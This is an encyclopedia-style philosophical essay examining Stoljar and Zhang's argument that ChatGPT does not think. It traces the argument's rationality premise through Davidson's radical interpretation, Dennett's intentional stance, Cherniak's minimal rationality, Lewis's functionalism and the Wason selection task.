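# Daniel Stoljar's rationality constraint on thought and its sources in the philosophy of mind

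## The argument and its premise that thinkers are rational

In the philosophy of mind, the argument from rationality is meant to show that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, does not think. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang (2024) build it from the ideas that thinkers are by nature rational and that ChatGPT would not be rational if it did think.

Stoljar and Zhang both work on introspection, which is how people know their own mental states. The directory PhilPeople lists Stoljar's *Ignorance and Imagination* (2006), in which he attributes the puzzle of how consciousness fits into the natural world to gaps in human knowledge. According to MINT Lab's *Zhihe (Vincent) Zhang*, Zhang studies the view that people form beliefs about their own minds by following rules such as "if P, believe that you believe P", and wants to find out whether such theories could help interpret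 language models.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Stoljar and Zhang write about ChatGPT. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, who reject the argument, restate it for language models in general and label its premises. With ChatGPT as the subject, it runs:

- **R1.** If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
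- **R2.** If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
- **Conclusion.** ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid. If ChatGPT thinks, then by R1 it is rational and by R2 it is not. Nothing can be both, so if both premises are true, ChatGPT does not think.

Anyone who maintains that ChatGPT thinks must therefore reject a premise. The premises also need support that does not come from the conclusion. In elementary logic, a conditional counts as true whenever its if-clause is false, so a reader who already denies that ChatGPT thinks can accept R1 and R2 without further argument. To persuade anyone else, Stoljar and Zhang have to give reasons for a view about what ChatGPT would be like if it did think.

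### Correct inference and the case for R2

Stoljar and Zhang use "rational" in a thinner sense than the everyday one, and Gottlieb and colleagues set out the definitions. An inference takes a thinker from one or more premise beliefs to a conclusion belief, for example from the belief that it rained last night to the belief that the ground is wet. An inference is correct if and only if the premise beliefs entail or confirm the conclusion belief. Premises entail a conclusion when it cannot be false while they are true. They confirm it when they give it real but less than conclusive support, as rain last night does for wet ground this morning. A subject is rational if and only if, in most cases, it makes correct inferences.

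Whether someone infers correctly does not depend on whether their premises or conclusions are true. Someone who believes that whales are fish and that all fish have gills, and who concludes that whales have gills, has inferred correctly from a false premise. Someone can also reach a series of true conclusions from premises that do not support them. So R2 is not about ChatGPT's factual errors, and it could apply even to a chatbot that made none.

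A subject can fail to meet the standard by reasoning badly, which makes it irrational, or by doing nothing that could be judged as good or bad reasoning, which makes it arational, as a rock is. Gottlieb and colleagues base part of their case against the argument on this difference. Stoljar and Zhang mean that ChatGPT is irrational, in the sense that if it made inferences, they would be incorrect.

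Their reason concerns what its beliefs would be about. A prompt to a language model, according to *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), amounts to a question about which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human language, and this stays true after developers fine-tune the model on human feedback. Stoljar and Zhang hold that ChatGPT's premise beliefs, if it had any, would always concern statistical patterns among words. Its conclusions, taken at face value, would concern the world. A thinker who went from the one to the other would commit use-mention fallacies all the time, that is, it would confuse words with what they stand for. ("Paris" has five letters; Paris has a river.)

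As an illustration, take this inference:

- Premise belief: in English text, "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is".
- Conclusion belief: Paris is the capital of France.

The premise does not entail the conclusion, since the French government could have moved to Lyon last week without changing any existing text. Whether it confirms the conclusion is harder to settle. A human reader who learned of this pattern would reasonably take it as good evidence, but only if they also believed that "Paris" names a certain city and that people who write about capitals mostly know what they are talking about. A ChatGPT whose beliefs were all about word patterns would lack those beliefs. In *Knowledge of Perception*, Stoljar applies the same test to an argument from "X's son is doing somersaults" to "X is watching his son do somersaults". He calls the argument terrible because its premise neither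 entails the conclusion nor gives it any reasonable support.

Perhaps ChatGPT's conclusions, like its premises, are only about tokens. It would then conclude only that "Paris" is the most likely next word, which the pattern does support. Gottlieb and colleagues report that Stoljar and Zhang concede this possibility but think it helps little, because ChatGPT would then make correct inferences only about tokens. But the definition, taken literally, counts a subject that mostly infers correctly about tokens as rational, so R2 would be false of ChatGPT. R2 holds only if the conclusion beliefs are about the world and the premise beliefs are not.

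The claim that the premise beliefs are only about words is also open to dispute. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that internal representations, and not just memorised text, drive some of what these models do, but takes no position on whether they represent features of text or of the wider world. If they represent the wider world, and if such states can amount to beliefs, ChatGPT could reason from premises about France. Gottlieb and colleagues cite experiments by Kenneth Li and colleagues as evidence that models can have such "world models". Li's team trained a network only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello and could then read the state of the board from its internal activity. A board game is much simpler than the wider world, and a readable internal state falls short of a belief, but the result is a reason not to assume that a network represents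 only symbols just because it learned from sequences of symbols.

Stoljar and Zhang contrast their argument from rationality with a better-known argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Stoljar and Zhang instead assume, for the sake of argument, that ChatGPT has beliefs, and find fault with how it moves from one belief to the next.

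### What kind of truth R1 is

According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang call R1 a "by-and-large" claim and regard it as compatible with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's findings on systematic errors in human judgement. They deny that it is analytic (true by the meanings of its words, as "bachelors are unmarried" is) or metaphysically necessary (true in every possible situation, as "water is H2O" is on the usual view). R1 can still look like a claim about what thinking is, because their abstract says that thinkers are "by their nature rational", and Stone's *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think*, a short notice from the lab where Zhang is an affiliate, describes the premise as a requirement on genuine thinking.

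These descriptions are in tension, because philosophers often assume that whatever belongs to a thing's nature belongs to it necessarily. The easiest way to reconcile them is to read "by their nature" as it is used in natural history. Dogs by nature have four legs, but a dog that loses one in an accident is still a dog. Such a generalisation describes the normal member of a kind and allows exceptions.

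"Rational" already means inferring correctly in most cases, so a person who sometimes commits the errors that Tversky and Kahneman documented still counts as rational. The words "by and large" in "thinkers are by and large rational" seem to allow for something further, which is that some thinkers are not rational. Someone who reasons that if a penguin is a bird, it flies, that it does not fly, and that it is therefore not a bird has applied a rule with exceptions to one of the exceptions. R1 is about ChatGPT in particular, so deriving it from the general claim about thinkers requires the added premise that ChatGPT, if it thinks, is not an exception.

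Without that addition, the argument can still make its conclusion probable. Suppose, to use invented figures, that someone gives ChatGPT an even chance of thinking and holds that 95 in 100 thinkers are rational. They then give a 47.5% chance that ChatGPT is a rational thinker, a 2.5% chance that it thinks but is not rational, and a 50% chance that it does not think. R2 rules out the first possibility, which leaves 52.5%. Thinking accounts for 2.5% of that, so the chance that ChatGPT thinks falls to one in 21. But someone who began 95% sure that ChatGPT thinks would end up at slightly under even odds. On this reading, the argument's strength depends heavily on how plausible it was to begin with that ChatGPT thinks.

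Stoljar's work on introspection suggests a different sense for the premise. According to the Friction podcast episode *152. Daniel Stoljar*, his book *The Introspection Principle* defends the rule that if you are in a conscious state, you should believe that you are, other things being equal and given certain background conditions. The connection is normatively necessary, meaning that it concerns what a person ought to believe, rather than a metaphysical necessity or a law of nature. In *Rationality and Acquaintance in Theories of Introspection*, Stoljar groups this rule with more familiar ones, such as the rule against inconsistent beliefs, and gives them all the same "other things being equal" clause.

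If R1 were purely normative, though, it could not combine with R2 to show that ChatGPT doesn't think. A thinker can infer badly even though it ought to infer correctly, just as people ought to avoid contradictions but sometimes don't. The argument therefore needs R1 to describe how thinkers actually are.

### What supports R1

Stoljar had linked the mind to rationality before 2024, but in a different way. In *Evans on transparency*, Stoljar (2019) holds that to be rational is in part to be under a requirement to believe that you are in a conscious state when you are in one. Stoljar there takes rationality as given and draws a consequence about self-knowledge. The 2019 claim does not yield R1, which goes from thought to rationality.

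In his chapter on acquaintance, Stoljar writes that rational agents are rational by definition, but that it is a "substantive assumption" that "we ordinary agents" are rational. He accepts this assumption in most cases, so long as the notion of rationality is not too idealised. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker made rationality part of what constitutes an introspective belief, and Stoljar objects in the same chapter that a person can have a belief with that content without being rational. He also holds that a creature can have experiences without rationality, and describes simple creatures that feel pain but cannot reason. So on his view, rationality is not built into each belief or required for experience. This does not contradict R1, which is about thinkers and is not a necessary truth, but R1 does not follow from it either.

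The chapter's notion of rationality is also more demanding in one respect. It requires thinkers to abide by principles through implicit knowledge of them, much as speakers abide by the grammar of their first language. Conforming to the principles is not enough, because that could happen by chance. The ChatGPT article defines rationality only by whether, and how often, premise beliefs support conclusion beliefs.

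Support for R1 has to come from the 2024 article, where Gottlieb and colleagues find one consideration. Stoljar and Zhang ask the reader to imagine a supposed thinker who never responds correctly to its evidence. None of its premise beliefs entails or confirms any of its conclusion beliefs. It might go from "it is raining" to "seven is an even number", or from "the kettle is hot" to "Napoleon was Danish". One could describe this individual as a thinker who is, in their phrase, "in this egregious sense irrational", or one could decide that it was never a thinker. Stoljar and Zhang judge that the second description is better, and say that considerations of this sort lead them to R1.

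They do not present the idea as new, and their abstract mentions "several different forms" of it in the philosophical literature. Gottlieb and colleagues report them as citing one earlier proponent, Elisabeth Camp, at page 286 of "Putting Thoughts to Work" (2009). Camp argues there that to have concepts, a creature must be able to recombine its representational abilities into many new thoughts, and to entertain those thoughts when the things they represent are not in front of it. The imagined case concerns what an onlooker had better assume about an individual, a kind of question that Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett had already made central to their accounts of belief.

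## Rationality as a condition of being interpreted

Donald Davidson approached belief through a thought experiment about what he called radical interpretation. An interpreter has to find out what people mean and what they believe when nobody has ever translated their language. Davidson wanted to show how belief and meaning depend on one another, and how someone could in principle work out both at once. He did not think people actually learn to understand each other this way.

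### Solving for belief and meaning together

The interpreter begins by noting which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, explains that this evidence alone reveals little about what the sentences mean, because people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. Suppose a villager accepts a certain sentence whenever dark clouds gather. It may mean that rain is coming, or that the ancestors are angry, if the villager believes that dark clouds are a sign of their anger. The interpreter could work out either the meaning or the belief from the other, but at the start knows neither.

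Davidson's own example involves ketches and yawls, two-masted boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Perhaps he has mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or perhaps he sees the boat correctly but uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, Davidson thinks the second explanation is more plausible. You then reinterpret his word to credit him with a reasonable belief.

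This is easy because you can take almost everything else for granted, including what "look" means and that your friend has noticed a boat. The radical interpreter has no such background and, according to Davidson, can get one only by assuming that the speaker is largely consistent and largely right. The interpreter provisionally gives each sentence a meaning that makes it true, as the interpreter sees it, on the occasions when the speaker accepts it. This is the principle of charity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides into a principle of coherence, about the consistency of the speaker's beliefs, and a principle of correspondence, about their truth.

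An essay in Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) describes how the work might go, roughly in this order:

1. The interpreter finds the logical words from patterns in the speaker's attitudes to sentences. If a speaker accepts "A ek B" when and only when they accept both A and B, then "ek" (an invented word) probably means "and".
2. The interpreter matches simple sentences to visible events. If the speaker is confident of a sentence when the coffee is ready, and not otherwise, it probably means that the coffee is ready.
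3. The interpreter works out the more theoretical words largely from what the speaker counts as evidence for applying them.

At the first stage, a speaker can't turn out to be thoroughly illogical. If someone regularly accepted "A ek B" while rejecting A, there would be no ground for thinking that "ek" meant "and", so the speaker would not be reasoning badly with "and". The third stage comes even closer to R1. If the interpreter learns the speaker's word for "infected" by seeing which symptoms lead the speaker to use it, the interpreter has already treated beliefs about symptoms as the speaker's reasons for beliefs about infection. Confirmation, which Stoljar and Zhang use to define correct inference, is therefore part of the method for finding out what the speaker believes.

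### From interpreters to thinkers

Davidson says that anyone who wants to understand others must interpret them charitably; charity "is not an option". So far this is a claim about interpreters, while R1 is about thinkers. Someone who can't be interpreted might still have thoughts, just as a cat that never sits still long enough to be weighed still has a weight.

In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson writes that thoughts and desires are by nature states that people are equipped to interpret, and that "what we could not interpret is not thought". If he is right, and nobody can interpret a creature without finding it largely rational, then every thinker is largely rational. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson invariably asks about the nature of belief by taking up the position of a radical interpreter. The essay questions this starting point but does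 not deny the conclusions he draws from it.

In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the step from claims about interpreters to claims about thinkers. They objected that how we find something out does not fix its nature. Even if a radical interpreter needs charity, nobody has shown that every believer must be open to radical interpretation. Real linguists, and children learning to talk, don't work from such thin evidence, since they bring knowledge or innate expectations about what human languages are like. Fodor pressed the point in a London Review of Books essay, *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*. Someone could use a language solely to set out inferences they wanted to evaluate, and Fodor saw no obvious reason why an outsider should be able to learn it. He explained that Davidson needs it to be learnable because a speaker can be interpreted only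 if they are at least minimally logically consistent. If every language had to be interpretable, Davidson could draw the substantial conclusion that everyone who has a language is at least that consistent.

The objection seriously weakens the argument from interpretability. But Davidson has another reason for linking thought to rationality, which doesn't depend on whether anyone can interpret anyone. He holds that a belief gets its content from its connections with other beliefs. Nobody can believe that a piece of ice is melting without having many true beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold and solid and turns into water.

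Stoljar and Zhang's imagined individual might go from "the kettle is hot" to "Napoleon was Danish", but would never conclude from the first belief that it should keep its hand away or that someone had recently boiled water. It is therefore hard to say what makes its state a belief about heat, or about a kettle. Gottlieb and colleagues ask why one should refuse to call this individual an irrational thinker. Davidson could answer that the description attributes particular beliefs to the individual while removing the connections to other beliefs that made them those beliefs.

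That answer relies on a disputed theory of content. Fodor defended a causal theory, on which, very roughly, an internal state is about kettles because kettles cause it in the right way. On this theory, a creature might have a belief about a kettle and draw only absurd conclusions from it. So a holist about content will readily accept the judgement that Stoljar and Zhang invite the reader to share, but a follower of Fodor has no particular reason to.

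Davidson's view would also support a stronger conclusion than the by-and-large truth that Stoljar and Zhang claim. If rational connections are part of what makes a state a belief, no possible thinker could lack them, so the imagined individual is not even a rare exception. Stoljar and Zhang could use the argument for their weaker conclusion, but they would then have to explain why it doesn't establish the stronger one.

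### How a rational thinker can be wrong

If interpreters simply maximised true belief, they would sometimes misread people. Richard Grandy gave an example in "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973). Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." A man in plain view is drinking water from a martini glass, and he is not a philosopher. The only man who really has a martini is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him, and he is a philosopher. If we take Paul to mean the man in the garden, his belief is true, but we can't explain how he came to hold it. Anyone who saw the glass would think Paul was wrong about the man in front of him.

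Grandy proposed a principle of humanity in place of charity. An interpreter should ascribe beliefs and desires so that their relations to one another and to the world are as much like the interpreter's own as possible. The principle allows Paul's mistake because the interpreter would have made it too.

Davidson's version of charity is closer to this than its name suggests. In 1974 he already told interpreters to make room for explicable error, and he later described one of his own. Walking home from Princeton one warm afternoon, he went through his neighbour's open door by mistake and sat down. The neighbour's wife offered him a drink, which he thought kind of her, since he believed he was in his own house. He noticed that the furniture seemed rearranged, then that much of it was new, and finally that the room was a mirror image of his own. An interpreter watching him would have had to ascribe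 to him the obviously false belief that he was at home, because only that belief made sense of his sitting down and of his surprise at being offered a drink.

"Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) extends the point from false belief to bad reasoning. Davidson describes irrationality as "a failure within the house of reason", unlike the mere absence of reason in blind physical forces. In his main example, adapted from Freud, a man stumbles on a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home he worries that it may stick out and hurt someone, so he gets off, goes back and returns it to the path. He has a reason for each action. But if he judged that the danger was not worth the trouble of going back, and went back anyway, he acted against his own principle of doing what he thinks best, all things considered. This is irrational only because he has that principle and has weighed the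 reasons on both sides.

To explain such cases, Davidson divides the mind into overlapping parts. A desire in one part can cause a belief or action in another without being a reason for it, as when a young man comes to believe that he has shapely calves just because he wants them. Each part must be more consistent than the mind as a whole, or the division would not explain anything. Davidson calls irrationality a matter of degree and does not say exactly how much a mind can contain, but he says that large departures from consistency undermine any attempt to describe someone in mental terms.

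On Davidson's account, people can be irrational in some respects but not all. The ChatGPT that R2 describes would exceed this limit, because its premise beliefs would never support its conclusions. Davidson would probably not call it irrational, since he reserves that word for failures against a background of success.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett arrived at a similar connection between belief and rationality by asking how people predict behaviour. In "Intentional Systems" (1971) he considered someone playing against a chess computer. The player could predict its next move from its physics, by tracing currents through its circuits. The player could also predict the move from its design, by working out what the program does with a given position and assuming that the machine is running properly. Neither method is practical against a good chess computer, so the player treats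 it as an opponent.

Dennett called this third approach the intentional stance. You treat the system as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then you predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. If your bishop threatens the computer's queen, the computer ought to know this and ought to want to keep its queen, so you expect it to move or defend it. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour you can reliably and extensively predict this way has beliefs.

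Davidson was stricter about the same example, and thought that people speak metaphorically when they say that computers play chess. He argued that a player who wants to win at chess needs a general idea of winning, and therefore of rules and games, along with other desires that can compete with the desire to win. But he and Dennett agree that anyone who ascribes beliefs to a system thereby treats it as rational.

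Stephen Stich thought this got ordinary practice wrong. In "Dennett on Intentional Systems" (1981), he described a boy selling lemonade at 12 cents a glass who gives a customer 11 cents change from a quarter. An ideally rational boy who knew the price and the value of the coins would have given back 13 cents. So if we take the intentional stance strictly, we must either deny that the boy knew these things or say that the stance does not apply to him at that moment. Stich found both options absurd, since the boy has simply miscalculated, and in everyday psychology we can easily say so while still crediting him with beliefs.

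Dennett replied in "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981). He denied ever having used "rational" to mean perfectly consistent, or able to see every consequence of one's beliefs. He then asked what the boy believes as he hands over the change. The boy might believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that the coins in his hand come to 13 cents. Yet if someone points out the mistake, he will probably blush and correct it, as if he had known better all along. Each belief fits badly with the rest of what he would say and do, and Dennett thought there need be no fact about which is the right one. Explaining the slip means leaving the intentional stance for the design stance and looking at how the boy does arithmetic.

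Stich's alternative, which resembles Grandy's, was that we ascribe beliefs by comparing others with ourselves rather than with an ideal. Dennett doubted that we could make this comparison without a standard. If I imagine that I am a suspension bridge in a high wind, what I imagine happening depends on how much I know about bridges. Similarly, he argued, I can pretend to have your beliefs and see what follows only if I have something like a theory of what follows from beliefs.

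Stich's example is compatible with R1. Stoljar and Zhang require only that a subject infer correctly in most cases, and a boy who miscounts once but otherwise runs his stall sensibly does so. Dennett's reply may even help them, because it suggests that if a subject's reasoning breaks down everywhere, there is no longer any fact about what the subject believes.

### Which beliefs charity gives ChatGPT

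An interpretivist, for whom believing something is a matter of being best interpreted as believing it, has good reason to accept R1. The same view makes R2 hard to defend. R2 depends on a particular assignment of beliefs to ChatGPT, and charity bears on which assignment is right. There are three main candidates:

| Reading | Premise beliefs about | Conclusion beliefs about | Inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
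| Mixed | words | the world | mostly incorrect |
| World only | the world | the world | mostly correct |
| Words only | words | words | mostly correct |

Stoljar and Zhang need the mixed reading, which a charitable interpreter would choose last. Suppose ChatGPT advises a driver not to take a lorry 4.5 metres high under a bridge with 4 metres of clearance. On the world-only reading, it has drawn a sound conclusion from two facts about heights, whereas on the mixed reading it has reached the same advice from beliefs about which words tend to follow which, and is right only by coincidence. Such coincidences would have to be very frequent, because leading models match or exceed human performance on benchmarks of graduate-level science and advanced mathematics, as Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

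An interpreter might be unable to choose between the world-only and words-only readings, but R2 is false on either. The interpreter's difficulty would not have surprised Davidson, because he and Quine both held that there is never a single correct way of assigning meanings and beliefs, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains.

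Grandy's principle does not support the mixed reading. Under this principle, an interpreter asks what a human would believe in ChatGPT's position. A person locked up with millions of pages in an unknown script, and no pictures, might learn which signs usually follow which. All their beliefs about the script, including their conclusions, would then be about signs. Someone who already knew the language would learn about the world. Neither person would regularly go from beliefs about signs to conclusions about France.

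Stoljar and Zhang could answer that charity has to give way to facts about how ChatGPT works. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes kinds of interpretation by the facts they start from. Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour. In David Lewis's "Radical Interpretation" (1974), a reply to Davidson, the task is to get from all the physical facts about a person, including what goes on inside their head, to their beliefs, desires and meanings. Chalmers adds a version for AI systems that starts from computational facts, such as a network's weights and activations, plus relevant facts about its environment.

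Behaviour alone gives Stoljar and Zhang little evidence for their argument. When asked why Paris is the capital of France, ChatGPT talks about governments and kings, not word frequencies. Davidson would in any case have refused to interpret it from a transcript. He argues in "Turing's Test" (1990) that typed answers can show that thought went into producing them, but not that the machine did the thinking, because a programmer may have supplied the connection between words and things. To find out whether a machine means anything, an interpreter has to know something of its history and see it respond to objects they can both observe. Even a machine that says "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range might mean nothing by it.

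This could lead to the conclusion that ChatGPT does not think, but without relying on R1. The argument would instead be that ChatGPT's words have no meaning for it, which is close to the argument by Bender and Koller that Stoljar and Zhang distinguish from their own. One could reply that text about squid traces back to squid through the people who wrote it, but Davidson holds that a machine must itself have learned from causal interactions with the world. He says that a computer that has never experienced a dog can't mean dog by the word "dog". Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), defend the idea that a model's sentences inherit their meaning from human text, as a photocopy does, but they see a difficulty in models' ability to invent new names for new things. Beliefs and intentions would explain this ability, so they think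 that an interpretivist has some reason to ascribe such states to language models, though they stress that on this view very simple creatures can have them too. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, chooses the approach most generous to the models and still finds only a limited range of mental states, though a system with few beliefs could still reason well from them.

Lewis's version suits Stoljar and Zhang better, since their case for R2 rests on how language models work, not on what they output. But Lewis kept a principle of charity, and another that requires an interpreter to assign Karl beliefs and desires that make his behaviour reasonable. Facts about ChatGPT's inner workings would have to be clear enough to outweigh both principles, and the fact that it learned by predicting tokens is not. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring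 from how a model was trained that it only predicts tokens. They are writing about abilities such as reasoning, but their warning applies equally to the step from "it learned from word patterns" to "its beliefs are about word patterns".

The mixed reading also interprets ChatGPT's conclusions and premises by different methods. It takes the conclusions at face value, as English sentences about the world, but takes the premises from an account of the machinery. An interpreter who relied only on behaviour would take both to be about the world, while one who relied only on the machinery might decide that both are about tokens or that both are about the world, depending on what the machinery turned out to be doing.

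Some findings favour the view that these networks represent the world. Chalmers describes a further step in Kenneth Li and colleagues' work on the network trained on Othello moves. They altered the internal activity that corresponded to a black piece on a certain square so that it corresponded to a white one, and the network's moves changed to suit the new position. In another experiment he discusses, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as one would expect if the edit had changed a belief about the tower and the model had drawn the obvious conclusion from it. Yet the edited model did not produce "the Eiffel Tower" when given "Rome has a tower called". Chalmers adds that the representation seems sensitive to words rather than concepts, and concludes that the method does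 not appear to reveal a robust representation of the proposition.

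## Weaker requirements from limited minds and functional roles

Interpretivists disagree about how much rationality a believer needs. In *Minimal Rationality* (1981), Christopher Cherniak complained that Davidson and Dennett tended to assume an ideal that no human meets, so that by their standard nobody would believe anything. He looked for a requirement that actual believers could satisfy, and developed it further in a 1986 book with the same title.

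### What a finite mind can manage

An ideally rational believer would draw every consequence of its beliefs. "It is raining" entails "it is raining or Napoleon was Danish", "it is raining or Napoleon was Dutch", and so on without end. Most of the consequences of any belief are too long to state in a lifetime. Cherniak points out that even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, could not draw them all, because it would still be finite.

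Requiring thinkers to infer only the useful consequences of their beliefs is still too demanding. When Cherniak wrote, mathematicians had spent more than two centuries trying to determine whether Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) follows from the axioms of arithmetic. They badly wanted to know, but nobody concluded from their failure that they did not believe the axioms.

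Perfect consistency is also unattainable. One way to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to write a truth table, with one line for each combination of truth values of the basic propositions, and look for a line that makes all the beliefs true. Two independent propositions give four lines, and ten give 1,024. In his book, Cherniak considers 138, which give 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. He imagines a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. It would need some 60 billion years to finish the table, three times the age he assumed for the universe.

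This is how long one method takes. A search can stop as soon as it finds a suitable line, and other methods are much quicker on many sets of beliefs. Whether a fast method exists for all sets is the P versus NP problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists as open. Cherniak's point about people does not depend on the answer, because people have beliefs without running any such check.

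He therefore replaced "all" with "some". He calls an action or inference "apparently appropriate" if, according to the agent's own beliefs, it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires. An agent with a particular set of beliefs and desires then faces these conditions:

| | Ideal condition | Minimal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Action | It would undertake all apparently appropriate actions. | It would attempt some of them, but not necessarily all. |
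| Inference | It would make all the sound inferences from its beliefs that are apparently appropriate. | It would make some of them, but not necessarily all. |
| Consistency | It would eliminate any inconsistency that arose in its beliefs. | It would eliminate some of those that arose, but not necessarily all. |

The minimal conditions are necessary for having beliefs. Cherniak leaves open whether they are sufficient.

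Even "some but not all" excludes a subject who makes no appropriate inferences. Suppose we ascribe to a woman the beliefs that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that she lives below the dam, along with a desire to stay alive. If she never concludes that the dam will break, she can't flee for that reason. A real believer could miss this inference once through carelessness. But if the woman drew no appropriate inferences from any of her supposed beliefs, they would never guide her actions, and ascribing them to her would not help anyone predict what she did. In a companion paper, "Feasible Inferences", Cherniak (1981) concludes that an agent must be able to make some inferences, but that there is no particular inference every agent must be able to make. Simon Evnine (2001) replies that certain particular logical abilities are universal among rational creatures.

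Cherniak adds a requirement of "negative rationality". If a creature acts at random, it will eventually do something appropriate to any given set of beliefs. So a believer must also refrain from enough of the actions that its beliefs and desires make inappropriate, and a similar limit applies to its inferences.

Dennett had asked what could guide the choice of a standard short of perfection. Cherniak answers that the believer's psychology can. People find some inferences harder than others, and they bring only a few of their beliefs to mind at once. If you are thinking both that playing the trumpet will anger the landlord and that you are playing it, it would be very odd not to conclude that the landlord will be angry. But missing that conclusion is much less serious if you have never put the two thoughts together. The limit on how many beliefs people bring to mind also explains many inconsistencies,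 since people use different beliefs in different situations and may never compare them.

Cherniak's inference condition requires that an agent would make some of the inferences that would be useful to it, whereas Stoljar and Zhang define a subject as rational if most of the inferences it does make are correct. A subject that did nothing but deduce "P and P" from "P" would meet their definition, since all its inferences would be correct, but Cherniak denies that it could have beliefs. Another subject might make enough useful inferences to meet Cherniak's condition and still make more bad inferences than good ones. Negative rationality limits the bad ones, but Cherniak does not set the limit at half. His argument therefore supports Stoljar and Zhang's verdict on the imagined individual who never infers correctly, but it does not establish that thinkers infer correctly in most cases.

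### Beliefs defined by their causes and effects

Cherniak bases his case on what observers need to predict behaviour, whereas functionalism yields a rationality requirement from an account of what beliefs are. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis defines a mental state as whatever state occupies a certain causal role, with specified connections to sensory stimuli and bodily behaviour.

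In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels explain how David Lewis gets from this definition to rationality. A gluon is whatever plays the role that particle physics gives to gluons. Lewis thinks "belief" gets its meaning in the same way, from the everyday psychology people use to explain one another. In that psychology, perception and reasoning produce beliefs, which lead to further beliefs and, together with desires, to action. Rationality comes in because the role specifies which states lead to which. Seeing rain typically produces the belief that it is raining, which typically leads to the belief that the streets are wet and to a search for an umbrella. A state that evidence never produced, and that never led to another belief or to any action, would not count as a belief.

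Brian Loar, another functionalist, had a further reason for wanting such an account. In *Mind and Meaning* (1981), he set out to explain the meaning of words by the mental states of the people who use them, so he could not explain beliefs by the meanings of the sentences that express them without circularity. He used functional roles instead, and treated propositions as labels for places in a network of states. Logical relations between the labels correspond to relations between the states, so someone in the state labelled "P and Q" will normally also be in the state labelled "P". A state can keep its place in the network even if one of its connections occasionally fails.

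Lewis allowed much larger failures. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980) he imagined a man whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach. The pain turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he doesn't want to get rid of it. Lewis thought this man could be in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in most human beings. A Martian with quite different insides can also be in pain, if he is in a state that plays that role among Martians.

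Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, extends the idea to belief, using the analogy of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. When a normal 58C is in a certain hardware state, it has a particular number in register 17. In a defective 58C, the same state may have different effects, so that nothing about that machine alone would justify saying that the number is in the register. Lewis says that it is there nonetheless, because that is what the state amounts to in 58Cs generally. Similarly, a man might believe that he is a fool even though the state has none of its usual effects in him. But Lewis insists that such failures "cannot be too common".

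A version of R1 that holds only by and large resembles Lewis's view, since it describes what is normal while allowing for exceptional thinkers. But Lewis thinks most cases must be normal, whereas Stoljar and Zhang deny that their premise is a necessary truth.

Lewis's account would help them fill a gap in their argument, which works only if ChatGPT is not one of the exceptions. On Lewis's view, an individual can be an exception only if most members of its kind are normal. The fault that R2 describes comes from how ChatGPT works in general, so every copy would have it. Similarly, if the factory had wired every 58C like the defective one, the state would never have been that of having the number in register 17. To call ChatGPT a mad thinker, someone would have to place it in a wider kind that includes rational thinkers and find an internal state that it shares with them.

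Lewis already faces the problem of which kind is relevant. He prefers a kind that includes us, includes the individual in question, does not make that individual exceptional, and is natural, as a species is. Eric Schwitzgebel's *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) describes a strange consequence. If a man is in a state that works like hunger in him and a few others but like pain in most people, Lewis says that he is in pain. If someone killed all the people in whom the state works like pain, the man would no longer be exceptional, and his pain would stop without any change in him. Lewis admitted that it seems wrong for one person's mental states to depend on other people, but he saw no way to respect that intuition fully and still allow for exceptions.

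### Testing the requirements on people

Any requirement on thinkers must be one that human beings meet, and experiments show that people go wrong on some very simple problems. In the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966, participants see four cards, for example A, B, 1 and 2, and know that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 1 on the other". The answer is A and 2, because only an A paired with another number would break the rule. Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason (1970) combined the results of four experiments with 128 participants. Of these, 59 chose the equivalent of A and 1, 42 chose the equivalent of A alone, and only five chose exactly the right pair.

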